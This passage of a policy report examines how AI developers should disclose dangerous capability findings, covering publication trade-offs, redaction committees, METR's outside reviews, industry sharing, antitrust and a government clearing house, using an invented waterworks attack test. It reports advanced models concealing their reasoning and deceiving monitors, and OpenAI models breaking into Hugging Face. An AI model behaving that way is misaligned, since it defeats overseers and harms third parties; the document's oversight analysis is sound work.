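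Some harms have no fix, so T has no end. Attackers will almost certainly obtain the finding eventually, and sharing it more widely only makes this happen sooner. Secrecy can still give defenders time to restrict the materials an attack would need or to look for a new defence. Defenders who can do neither gain very little from the details.

### When publication helps defence more than attack

Whether a fix exists is central to the argument of *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). People who find software flaws usually publish them eventually, after giving the maker time to prepare a fix. AI researchers had started to use the same reasoning to defend publishing risky work, and Shevlane and Dafoe examine whether the conditions that make this reasoning sensible for software also hold for AI.

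Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Publication adds little to the danger from attackers who would have discovered the knowledge anyway or who could not use it. Who falls into the zone depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight mostly helps strong teams that had narrowly missed it, while finished code helps people who could not have written it.

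Disclosure helps defenders if they did not already know of the danger, if more people will now work on a solution, and if a solution exists and is easy to spread. Software flaws often meet all these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Fixes for physical locks are harder to spread. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Disclosure does even less for defenders against nuclear weapons, since the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

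According to the paper, much AI misuse resembles the locks because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and would do so more often than for software flaws.

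The strongest objection came from researchers who had already published such work. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington then published Grover, a model built to write fake news, arguing that attackers could easily make their own and defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. In terms of the model above, these researchers believed λ was already high, so secrecy would mostly slow defenders.

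Shevlane and Dafoe replied that some attackers could build such a model but many could not, and that a decision about publication has to consider both groups. They also doubted how much defenders would gain, because attackers could discard any text that a detector caught. Grover's team found that the remaining text was harder to detect.

They added that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same result. If every group reasons that way, each will publish because it expects the others to. A developer estimating λ should therefore count attackers who will find the flaw themselves. If it also counts rivals who might publish, it may disclose a flaw that those rivals would have kept secret if it had.

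The argument for secrecy is weaker when a model finds an ordinary software flaw, because the maker can usually send out a patch. The waterworks controller is an intermediate case, because the manufacturer can correct the code but someone may have to visit every plant to install the fix.

### The case for sharing by default

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues that evaluators should generally publish what they learn. Its author had supported the creation of ARC Evals and wanted the team to share more, including test tasks, results, detailed discussion of models' strengths and weaknesses, and in some cases how the testers built an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps.

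The post argues that underestimating AI is itself dangerous. Developers decide how well to protect a model partly by asking what a thief could do with it, so those who underrate it will protect it poorly. Even a cautious developer may wrongly assume that its model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments tend to act when they see evidence of dangerous capabilities, and clear public results make reckless positions harder to defend. Outsiders would learn the most from such results, because people who build models already have a good sense of what the models can do. The author thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

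The main objection is that publishing capability results speeds up AI development. Impressive scores attract money, and detailed accounts of a model's weaknesses show researchers what to improve. Society would then have less time to prepare for more dangerous systems. The author accepted that both effects were real but made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times larger.

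Part of the reply is that leading developers were already moving about as fast as they could, so more enthusiasm would add little. The author also expected early investment to use up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. Advancing AI agents by one day now might slow future progress by half a day, though the author considered anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. That could still be worthwhile, because a day of safety research or policymaking is more useful once powerful systems exist to study. Others believe that early investment makes later progress even faster. The author disagreed but conceded that the question was not simple. If those critics are right, sharing has a larger downside than the post assumes.

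The post is mainly about the risk that AI systems will take control from people, and it treats faster progress as the main drawback of openness. It barely discusses criminals who could copy an attack from a published transcript, so its reasoning supports publishing scores and test designs more strongly than prompts or attack code. But it also challenges the idea that silence is the cautious choice when a developer is unsure. In the author's view, limiting what the public understands about AI could itself have catastrophic consequences, so a developer should have to justify withholding a result just as it would have to justify publishing one.

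## Who inside a company sees a finding and how outsiders check what is withheld

If a developer has to justify withholding a result, the person who hears the justification usually works for the developer. The company has to decide who classifies the finding, who may read it, who can object, and when to review the decision.

### Who sees a result first

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. Under OpenAI's policy, evaluation results went into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that advised the company's leaders. The leaders could decide without the group, and the board could reverse their decision. Under Anthropic's policy, reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy. Both officers shared their decisions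 with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Under Amazon's policy, any result above the company's danger threshold went to the head of the model team, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers.

These rules establish who must be told of a result, but not who may read all of it. In the waterworks case, the engineers building safeguards need the transcripts, and whoever checks the test needs the full sixty pages. The chief executive can decide on the release from the two-page summary, and rank alone is no reason to receive the attack code. Sales staff need only the release date. A list like this can still leave out someone useful, such as an engineer in another department who used to install pump controllers and would have recognised the same flaw in a second product.

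### A procedure for withholding

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that a committee approve each restriction. The committee would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject. A company's own safety team could replace the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but claims about safety would still need a named external reviewer. The strictest rules apply to results that help justify releasing a model, as in the waterworks case, which would need a standing committee that keeps minutes, like the boards that review medical research on people.

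The committee chooses from four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, or delayed release, in which the company announces the restriction now and publishes the material once the risk has fallen. It then signs a form with five parts. If any part is missing, that is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. For the waterworks finding, the form might look like this:

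| Part of the form | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how and at what scale | A novice who had got onto a waterworks' network could take over its pumps with the attack code. Thousands of plants use the controller. |
| How plausible and how serious the harm is | Plausible: 11 of 20 novices succeeded with the model's help, though they started with direct access to the controller. A town could lose its water for several days. |
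| Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk | Yes. The test design and scores make sense without the flaw, prompts, transcripts and code. |
| Level of disclosure | Publication with redactions. The government institute receives the full report as a vetted outsider. |
| When to reconsider | After 90 days, or sooner if the manufacturer issues a repair or someone else reports the flaw. |

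The company would also publish a log entry. In it, the committee might explain that it withheld a cybersecurity evaluation's prompts, transcripts and attack code because they could help an intruder, that one government body has access to them, and that the committee will review the decision on a given date. The members would sign the entry by name so that critics know whom to question.

Anyone could then object that the restriction was too broad, that the committee lacked independence or that the review date had passed. A new committee would hear the objection, and at least half its members must have had no part in the first decision. But a waterworks manager who read the log would have no reason to think it concerned her pumps.

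A more serious gap is that the form covers who could misuse the material but not who could reduce the harm. The committee could complete every line properly and never telephone the manufacturer. A sixth line could list the defenders and when the company will tell them. The review date also matters because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. If the committee waited a year to reconsider, attackers might already know about the flaw.

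Nobody has shown that the procedure works. The paper tested a related scoring scheme on eight published studies, and it presents its wider code as a proposal that still needs trials. It also acknowledges that a company adopting the code alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoided.

### When silence pays

A committee made up mostly of employees has a conflict of interest. If the developer announces that its model helps novices attack industrial equipment, it may lose customers, face questions from regulators or have to postpone the release. Redactions that protect the pumps may also help keep the release on schedule, and an outsider who sees only the published version cannot tell which reason mattered more. *Epistemic Norms* warns that without a procedure for deciding what to withhold, the exception for hazardous information could become a cover for selective secrecy. The developer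 can also benefit from publicizing a finding, because calling a model dangerously capable advertises its abilities.

The developer may also write the threshold that determines whether it has a finding to announce. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" people who might build them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Because it disclosed both facts, readers can judge the change. Readers told only that the models were below the threshold could easily assume that the models cannot give significant help.

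### Letting an outsider read the full report

One remedy is to let an outsider read the unredacted report and say publicly whether the redactions were justified. METR (2025), a nonprofit, did this for Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model might deliberately undermine the people using or overseeing it. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions, and METR obtained further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR concluded that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions "on balance".

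Anthropic repeated the arrangement for Claude Opus 4.6. METR read an unredacted sabotage report dated 11 February and then a revised version dated 3 March. METR says in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the revised version generally represented the evidence clearly but would be improved in places by further analysis. METR was therefore judging Anthropic's reasoning as well as its redactions.

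A third review covered the risk of catastrophe from models automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026), this report contained no specific redactions for the reviewers to judge. The reviewers also used evidence from METR's previous review, for which they had seen five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each conclusion that relied on unpublished evidence. Since Anthropic had not yet published its planned changes, METR (2026) promised another review if the final text changed its opinions. Without such a promise, a company could edit its report after receiving a favourable review. METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

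Readers of these reviews still have to trust METR, but they no longer depend only on the company that made the redactions. The reviewer also needs expertise in the subject of the redacted text. Someone qualified to assess an argument about sabotage may not know whether a missing paragraph about a virus would help anyone make the virus. Even when a redaction is justified, that doesn't show whether anyone has warned the people at risk.

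Other reviews have given companies more control. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied unpublished information, but METR did not need their approval for the report. This improved on earlier arrangements, which required approval for some evaluation reports. But any of the four could withdraw silently before agreeing to the use of its information. Each could also remove or anonymise any unpublished detail about itself, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some of the removed details supported METR's main claims.

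After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its models had done. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI could redact any unpublished information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators explained how significant the redactions were, so readers had some idea of what they were missing, but OpenAI could have removed far more.

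An outside reader is a stronger check on what a company withholds than the company's own model. The Next Web reports that Claude had reviewed an incident that Anthropic withheld from the public. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not done so when the article appeared.

### What evaluators learn and what they publish

An outsider can judge a redaction only after seeing the redacted material. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, which combine access to the model with information about it. The table lists the information about the company's own evaluations that each level includes.

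| Level | Access to the model | Information about the company's own evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluators put questions to the model and read its answers | Minimal: brief statements about the results, which may be only a yes or no |
| 2 | They can also see some of its internal workings and train it on their own data | Substantial: methods, sample sizes and margins of error |
| 3 | They have full access to its internal workings | Comprehensive: full reports, transcripts and tests of the safeguards |

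OpenAI once gave METR a minimal statement confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Such a statement offers some reassurance about the findings, but it doesn't help an evaluator judge a redaction. An evaluator needs to see the withheld passages to do that, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's reports.

Full reports may contain details about pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security, using confidentiality agreements, and removing sensitive material that is not central to the results. Removing material needs care, because if the company does it before the evaluator sees the report, the evaluator can't check what was withheld any better than the public can.

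Short deadlines also limit what evaluators can learn. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which was enough to find obvious problems, but they would have struggled to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Evaluators decide separately what to tell the public. *Embedded Assessments*, which is about reviewers who work inside a developer's offices, compares four options for publication. Publishing nothing may persuade more companies to admit reviewers, but the public then cannot press those companies to fix anything. Publishing only a statement that the review happened can mislead readers, who may assume that the company passed.

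A summary gives the conclusions without enough evidence to check them. The company and outsiders may also disagree about what it should include, such as a near miss that harmed nobody but exposed a serious weakness. A detailed report lets readers separate well-supported conclusions from tentative ones, but it is also more likely to reveal something an attacker could use.

The paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months. The evaluator would control the text and say whether any redactions affected the conclusions, and the company could remove only certain kinds of material. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a similar limit. He would allow redactions for security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and other parties' confidential information, but not simply because a finding was unfavourable. Commercial sensitivity is the hardest of these grounds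 to police, since almost any bad result could cost a company money.

Some agreements might also include an exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings and publish only the review's purpose and dates. This could attract companies that would otherwise refuse a review, but it would also let them suppress the reports the public most needed to see.

An evaluator may find something too serious to leave to a published report. *Embedded Assessments* recommends first telling a senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body if the response is inadequate. In exceptional cases, the evaluator could send a government body a largely unredacted account, though the paper concedes that this may be hard to arrange while companies admit evaluators voluntarily. In the waterworks case, the head of safety wrote the summary and helped decide who saw it, so an evaluator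 who disagreed with her would need to be able to take the finding to someone above her.

### What developers promise to share

None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression, so all scored 0% on that criterion. Anthropic's arrangements with METR suggest that a company may do more in practice than its policy requires, but without a written promise, the company could offer the next evaluator worse terms.

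The companies differed more in what they promised to say about their own results, with scores ranging from 0% to Anthropic's 77%. Anthropic had committed to publishing summaries, informing its staff and oversight bodies, and notifying the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its basic standard. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. OpenAI promised to publish the factors behind its decisions on major releases and to let employees request summaries of test results, but it did not promise to alert anyone if a model reached Critical, the highest level in its policy. Google DeepMind scored 43%. It aimed to inform the authorities if a model crossed one of its thresholds and posed a material risk to public safety, but it did not commit to publishing results.

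These scores measure written promises, and a company with a vague policy may still behave well. The wording matters most when a promise becomes hard to keep. In February 2025, xAI's policy committed it to notifying law enforcement immediately. By August, the policy said only that xAI "may" do so. The August version also said that xAI might give unredacted copies of its publications to vetted outside testers or government agencies, but it did not commit xAI to doing so.

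Anthropic has since released a third version of its policy, which dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained this change at length, whereas xAI had weakened its commitments without clear justification. A public explanation lets critics dispute a company's reasoning even if they cannot reverse the decision.

### What employees may say outside

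When official channels fail, the public may depend on employees for warnings. In November 2026, the news outlet Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release* summarises the report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said the most advanced models increasingly concealed their reasoning and gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

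The Anthropic and OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about unreleased models were anonymous, so readers could not weigh each person's knowledge or motives. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Greg Casar, a member of Congress, as saying that Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees. Whether they can speak openly depends on their contracts, their employers' policies and the law.

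Some companies' policies promise to protect people who report safety concerns. Anthropic's, as Stelling and colleagues assessed it, let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about that officer could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Microsoft offered anonymity and protection from retaliation to people who used its internal channels. xAI's protection extended to reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI had a whistleblower policy, but its safety framework did not promise to protect people who used that policy from retaliation.

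Legal protection is firmer than a company's own policy, which the company can rewrite. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not prevent or punish such a report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a person inside the company with power to act on it. This protection does not cover reports to journalists, so an employee who spoke to Axios would have needed protection from another source.

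Freedom to criticise a company does not include permission to publish its secrets. Someone who tells a reporter that a model helps novices attack industrial equipment, and that the company has not warned the manufacturer, has given the public a reason to act. Adding the attack code would put plants that use the equipment at risk without strengthening the complaint. Companies could make the limits clearer by telling staff in advance which facts about a restricted finding they may discuss, such as its existence, the date of the decision and whether anyone has warned those at risk.

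Outside evaluators usually sign confidentiality agreements before they see anything. *Embedded Assessments* recommends that these agreements preserve whistleblowing rights and protect evaluators from retaliation by the developer and their own employer. Developers may want to review a disclosure first to remove sensitive details, but a long review could use up the warning time the disclosure was meant to provide.

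## Sharing findings between competing developers

The developer in the waterworks case probably has a competitor whose next model will be just as good at attacking pump controllers. If the competitor heard about the finding, it could run the same test and add safeguards before release. Shevlane and colleagues considered such reports vital for helping other developers avoid training dangerous systems. But a warning about an unreleased model also reveals how capable that model is, and the competitor may respond by working faster and testing less.

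### How a result changes a rival's incentives

Shevlane and colleagues feared that a company would treat a rival's results as news about its next product and rush to release its own. Dangerous capabilities also tend to grow with general ability, so one alarming score could convince a company that it was falling behind and had to cut safety work to catch up. They therefore suggested that developers tell each other only that a model had crossed a danger threshold, and share more once it was released. But developers would promptly report alignment problems, such as a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend. Under this policy, a competitor would hear that a model had crossed a cyber threshold but might wait three months to learn that the danger involved industrial controllers, and could release its own model in the meantime.

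Telling rivals more can also make a race safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology, and *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* applies the analysis to AI. Shevlane and colleagues cited their work in support of the warning about sharing. In the model, each competitor trades safety against speed, and a disaster harms everyone. When competitors learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are nearly level cut safety drastically to win. On balance, the race was less dangerous when capabilities were public than when each competitor knew only its own, except when even a small lead almost guaranteed victory. The concern about sharing therefore applies most to companies that have similar capabilities and expect the winner to take nearly everything.

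*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers weak support for the idea that falling behind makes people careless. It analyses the choices of 338 people who played an imaginary AI race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the risk of a setback at the end. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent did and, in some of the analyses, when they were behind. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis after their original hypotheses, about the level of risk and players' attitudes to it, had failed. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas a dangerous model can harm everyone.

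Complete openness might remove the reason to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing through a period of very rapid AI progress, which takes them 18 months but would take 69 under a common rule. If every company published its capability findings at once, all would slow to the coordinated pace because none could get ahead. This presumably works only if the published material lets rivals catch up, and material that useful would often help attackers too. If a company disclosed only that its model had crossed a threshold, rivals would learn that they were behind but not how to catch up.

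### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Six developers have agreed to share some findings despite these worries. In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that proposed the biology reporting tiers, signed a voluntary agreement. They had spent the previous year working out its scope with their experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The companies sharing information are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers:

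- weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks or training data that someone has tampered with
- threats to the models, including likely attackers and their methods
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or the ability to act without human control

The waterworks finding would fall under the last heading, so the developer could send it to the other five. It would not reach the controller's manufacturer through the agreement, because the manufacturer is not a member.

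Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving tests, safeguards, monitoring and plans for handling incidents, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A company can keep a rival's report from its product teams, but an executive who has read that the rival's model can take over a pump controller will still know this when setting the next release date.

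Little is public about how the companies have used the agreement. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said that members had shared the kinds of information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May the Forum said that these exchanges had led to concrete improvements in safety and security. Neither account describes a company telling the others about a dangerous capability, or gives the time between a test and such a warning. The full agreement is not public, as the online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out, so outsiders cannot check how the companies enforce it.

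Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI and smaller developers were still not members of the Forum in mid-2026. The Forum planned to try sharing with some non-members, starting with other companies that build the most advanced models.

### What competition law allows

Competition law restricts what rivals may agree to do. US courts can treat some agreements, such as limits on output, as illegal in themselves. They judge others by the "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with any benefit to it. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, companies that defend a restriction on grounds of public safety do not fare well even under the rule of reason.

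A developer probably runs little legal risk by sending a competitor a newly discovered jailbreak. If it also tells the competitor that its unreleased model has crossed a cyber threshold and will come out three months late, it reveals commercial plans. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, notes that competition policy sometimes treats release dates as commercially sensitive. He suggests that companies share only what is necessary, or go through a third party or a government.

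US agencies faced a similar problem with cybersecurity. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that competition law should not prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats, and Congress added legal protection for such sharing the next year. But the agencies' statement concerned technical information, such as signs of an attack, and according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, it does not necessarily settle questions about AI capabilities or release dates.

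Legal uncertainty may stop exchanges that a court would allow. Just Security reports that company lawyers hesitate to let researchers contact their counterparts directly, and that official opinions often take months. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and later sought comments on a replacement (DLA Piper, 2026).

The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that competition law had made its members careful even about discussing how to detect distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. They had not discussed how to counter it. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation but were unsure what the law allowed.

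Officials have been less worried about antitrust law than AI companies have. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with such an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet with any company that had a concern.

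An agreement to slow down is legally riskier than an exchange of findings because a court could see it as a limit on output or innovation, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns. But the two may be hard to separate if a developer's warning persuades a rival to delay a release. Reassurance from officials would not stop private lawsuits. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that plaintiffs accused the four companies in September 2026 of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

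The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July, would protect companies that share information about serious AI security risks. They could also agree to delay a release if they first notified the Justice Department. Recipients would have to use the information for security and limit other uses, and the bill would not permit companies to fix prices or exchange information about prices and costs. A company claiming protection would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose. That could be difficult for a developer that wanted to prevent harm but also stood to gain from a rival's delay. The Just Security article was written by supporters of the bill who advised its sponsors. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law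 was enough.

### Why a competitor may not believe a warning

Even with legal protection for sharing a warning, a rival may suspect exaggeration, because the company giving the warning gains time if the rival pauses. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines this problem with two competing laboratories. Each has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

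Even a compelling warning may not lead either laboratory to act. Each fears losing its position in the race, so it sets too high a risk threshold for acting. The paper calls this a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after conditions have changed, much as the laboratories keep racing after the evidence has turned against racing.

A laboratory might try to force a response by showing only its most alarming results. The paper finds that this can undermine trust in shared evidence. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance of imminent danger. An honest rival sends a warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not, so a warning raises the laboratory's estimate to 50%, or 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09). If the rival exaggerates and sends a warning 40% of the time when there is no danger, the same warning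 raises the estimate only to 20%, or 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36).

The laboratory could then run its own rough test. If a positive result is four times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, getting one brings the estimate back up to 50%. This fits the paper's conclusion that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. A sender that expects its rival to check also has less to gain from exaggerating.

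Unlike these two laboratories, real companies have other competitors, so even if two trusted each other enough to pause, the others could overtake both. Their warnings are also only partly private, because METR has seen unpublished evidence from several companies, and governments test models too. An outsider who had tested both companies' models could confirm a warning without giving either company the other's methods.

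Companies also sometimes act alone. OpenAI paused some training and work on its next model after its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight. Because the pause followed a real break-in, it is poor evidence that OpenAI would have stopped for an internal test result. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another theoretical model, predicts that a limited disaster might speed up the race, and would barely slow it unless the disaster changed what companies stood to gain or lose, for example through new liability rules.

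The assumption that warnings look manipulative seems realistic. Ferguson's "moat-digging" remark was about an exemption rather than a warning, but it showed the same suspicion that companies use safety to gain an advantage.

A rival that can almost verify a warning on its own probably has a similar model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such close competitors to cut safety the most. They can still cooperate, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they issued a joint statement about their cryptographic discoveries. A company further behind might need the prompts and test items to check a claim, and those are riskier to share than a score.

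### Sharing in stages

A developer could begin sharing findings before its model is dangerous enough to cause alarm. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes watching for "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Pistillo and Stix give the example of a burglar who cannot open a vault without locksmithing skills, which in turn require good hand-eye coordination. Developers would agree on the steps towards each danger and group them into zones leading up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. In the waterworks example, a model might first learn to read a controller's software, then to exploit a published flaw, and later to find a new one.

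The developer would report each capability when an internal test first revealed it, before releasing the model. In 2024, developers still published much of this information at release or later. OpenAI released GPT-4o that May but did not publish its safety report until August.

Under the proposal, developers would send reports to government AI safety institutes rather than to competitors, with tighter security as a model approached the red line. Pistillo and Stix argue that a neutral recipient that kept the reports confidential could greatly reduce the race Shevlane and colleagues feared, so developers would not need to wait until release to share details. But competitors would then learn nothing unless the institute warned them. The institute could ask every developer to test for a particular skill without saying who had found it, though there are so few leading companies that developers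 might guess.

A serious objection is that early signals are often wrong. A model must have the precursor capability before it can become dangerous, but many models may have it and never become dangerous. For example, a model that can help write a virus protocol may not be able to help with the laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum warns that tight deadlines can make incident reports premature and unreliable, and that too many reports can bury the important ones.

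The signals may also fail to appear. Shevlane and colleagues noted that some capabilities emerge only in larger models, so tests on smaller ones can miss them. Researchers can overlook a skill in an existing model, too. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance.

False alarms do less damage if developers match the response to the strength of the evidence. An early signal might justify asking a competitor to run one more test, while a request to delay a release would need much stronger evidence. The Forum also considers voluntary sharing better suited to uncertain signals than formal reporting is. But even warnings that ask little of the recipient can damage the sender's credibility. After several false alarms, a competitor may not know whether the sender was mistaken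 or was trying to slow it down, and it may ignore the next warning.

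## How a finding reaches governments and travels within them

A government can settle some doubts that competing developers cannot, because it can test each developer's models and has no model of its own to launch. It can also warn waterworks, banks and hospitals, which a rival developer has little reason to do. But the agency that receives a finding may not be the one that can act on it.

### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

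*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest plan for getting a finding to the right agency. The researchers interviewed 66 experts and borrowed their basic idea from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw usually tell those who can fix it before telling the public. Under the plan, anyone who discovers a dangerous capability reports it to a clearing house in the US government, which judges how urgent it is and alerts the people who can reduce the harm.

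Reports could come from a developer's own testers, contractors such as METR, independent researchers or government evaluators. Developers would have a legal duty to report by a deadline. An academic who found something while testing a company's model would tell the company, and could go directly to the clearing house if the company failed to pass it on.

The report would identify the model and developer, mark how sensitive the information was, and describe every dangerous-capability test and its results. It would also cover safeguards, emergency plans and the computing power used in training. O'Brien and colleagues would leave out the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning methods, because these are trade secrets that a thief could use to build a competing model. They would also give the clearing house only the information it needs to sort reports, so it could work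 without the attack code from the waterworks test.

The researchers suggest ranking reports by adapting a method that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses for software flaws. CISA gives each flaw one of four labels (Track, Track*, Attend or Act) based on factors such as how easily attackers could exploit it and how badly the public might suffer. An AI version would need agreed definitions, since one official might take "high" impact to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand. Reports from trusted sources could carry an electronic signature that moved them up the queue, but an unknown researcher with an important finding might then wait longer.

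Each kind of danger would have a working group with a lead agency. The researchers tentatively assign cyberattacks to CISA, biological weapons to the Department of Health and Human Services, and nuclear weapons to the National Nuclear Security Administration. The clearing house would handle models that act outside human control, because no existing agency has that job. Groups could include AI companies and other private defenders, and everyone in a group would receive a report at once. A report of a threat to hundreds of lives would go to the President and the National Security Council.

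O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the clearing house would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually. The upper end of that range is about 20 reports a week, which would leave little time to investigate a puzzling one.

### The waterworks finding, day by day

The table shows how the finding from the developer's waterworks test would have reached governments if this system had existed when the test finished. The dates and decisions are invented, but the route follows the proposal.

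| Day | Who learns of the finding | What they receive | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's head of safety | The full sixty-page report | Decides that the company must report it |
| 2 | The clearing house | The model's name, the scores, the test design and the planned safeguards | Classes it as a cyber threat and ranks it "Attend" |
| 3 | The cyber working group, led by CISA | The same report without the testers' names | CISA gets the transcripts and attack code from the developer and asks the government's AI institute to repeat the test |
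| 10 | CISA | The institute's result, 9 successes out of 20 | Raises the rank to "Act" |
| 11 | The controller's manufacturer | The flaw and proof that an attack works | Starts on a repair |
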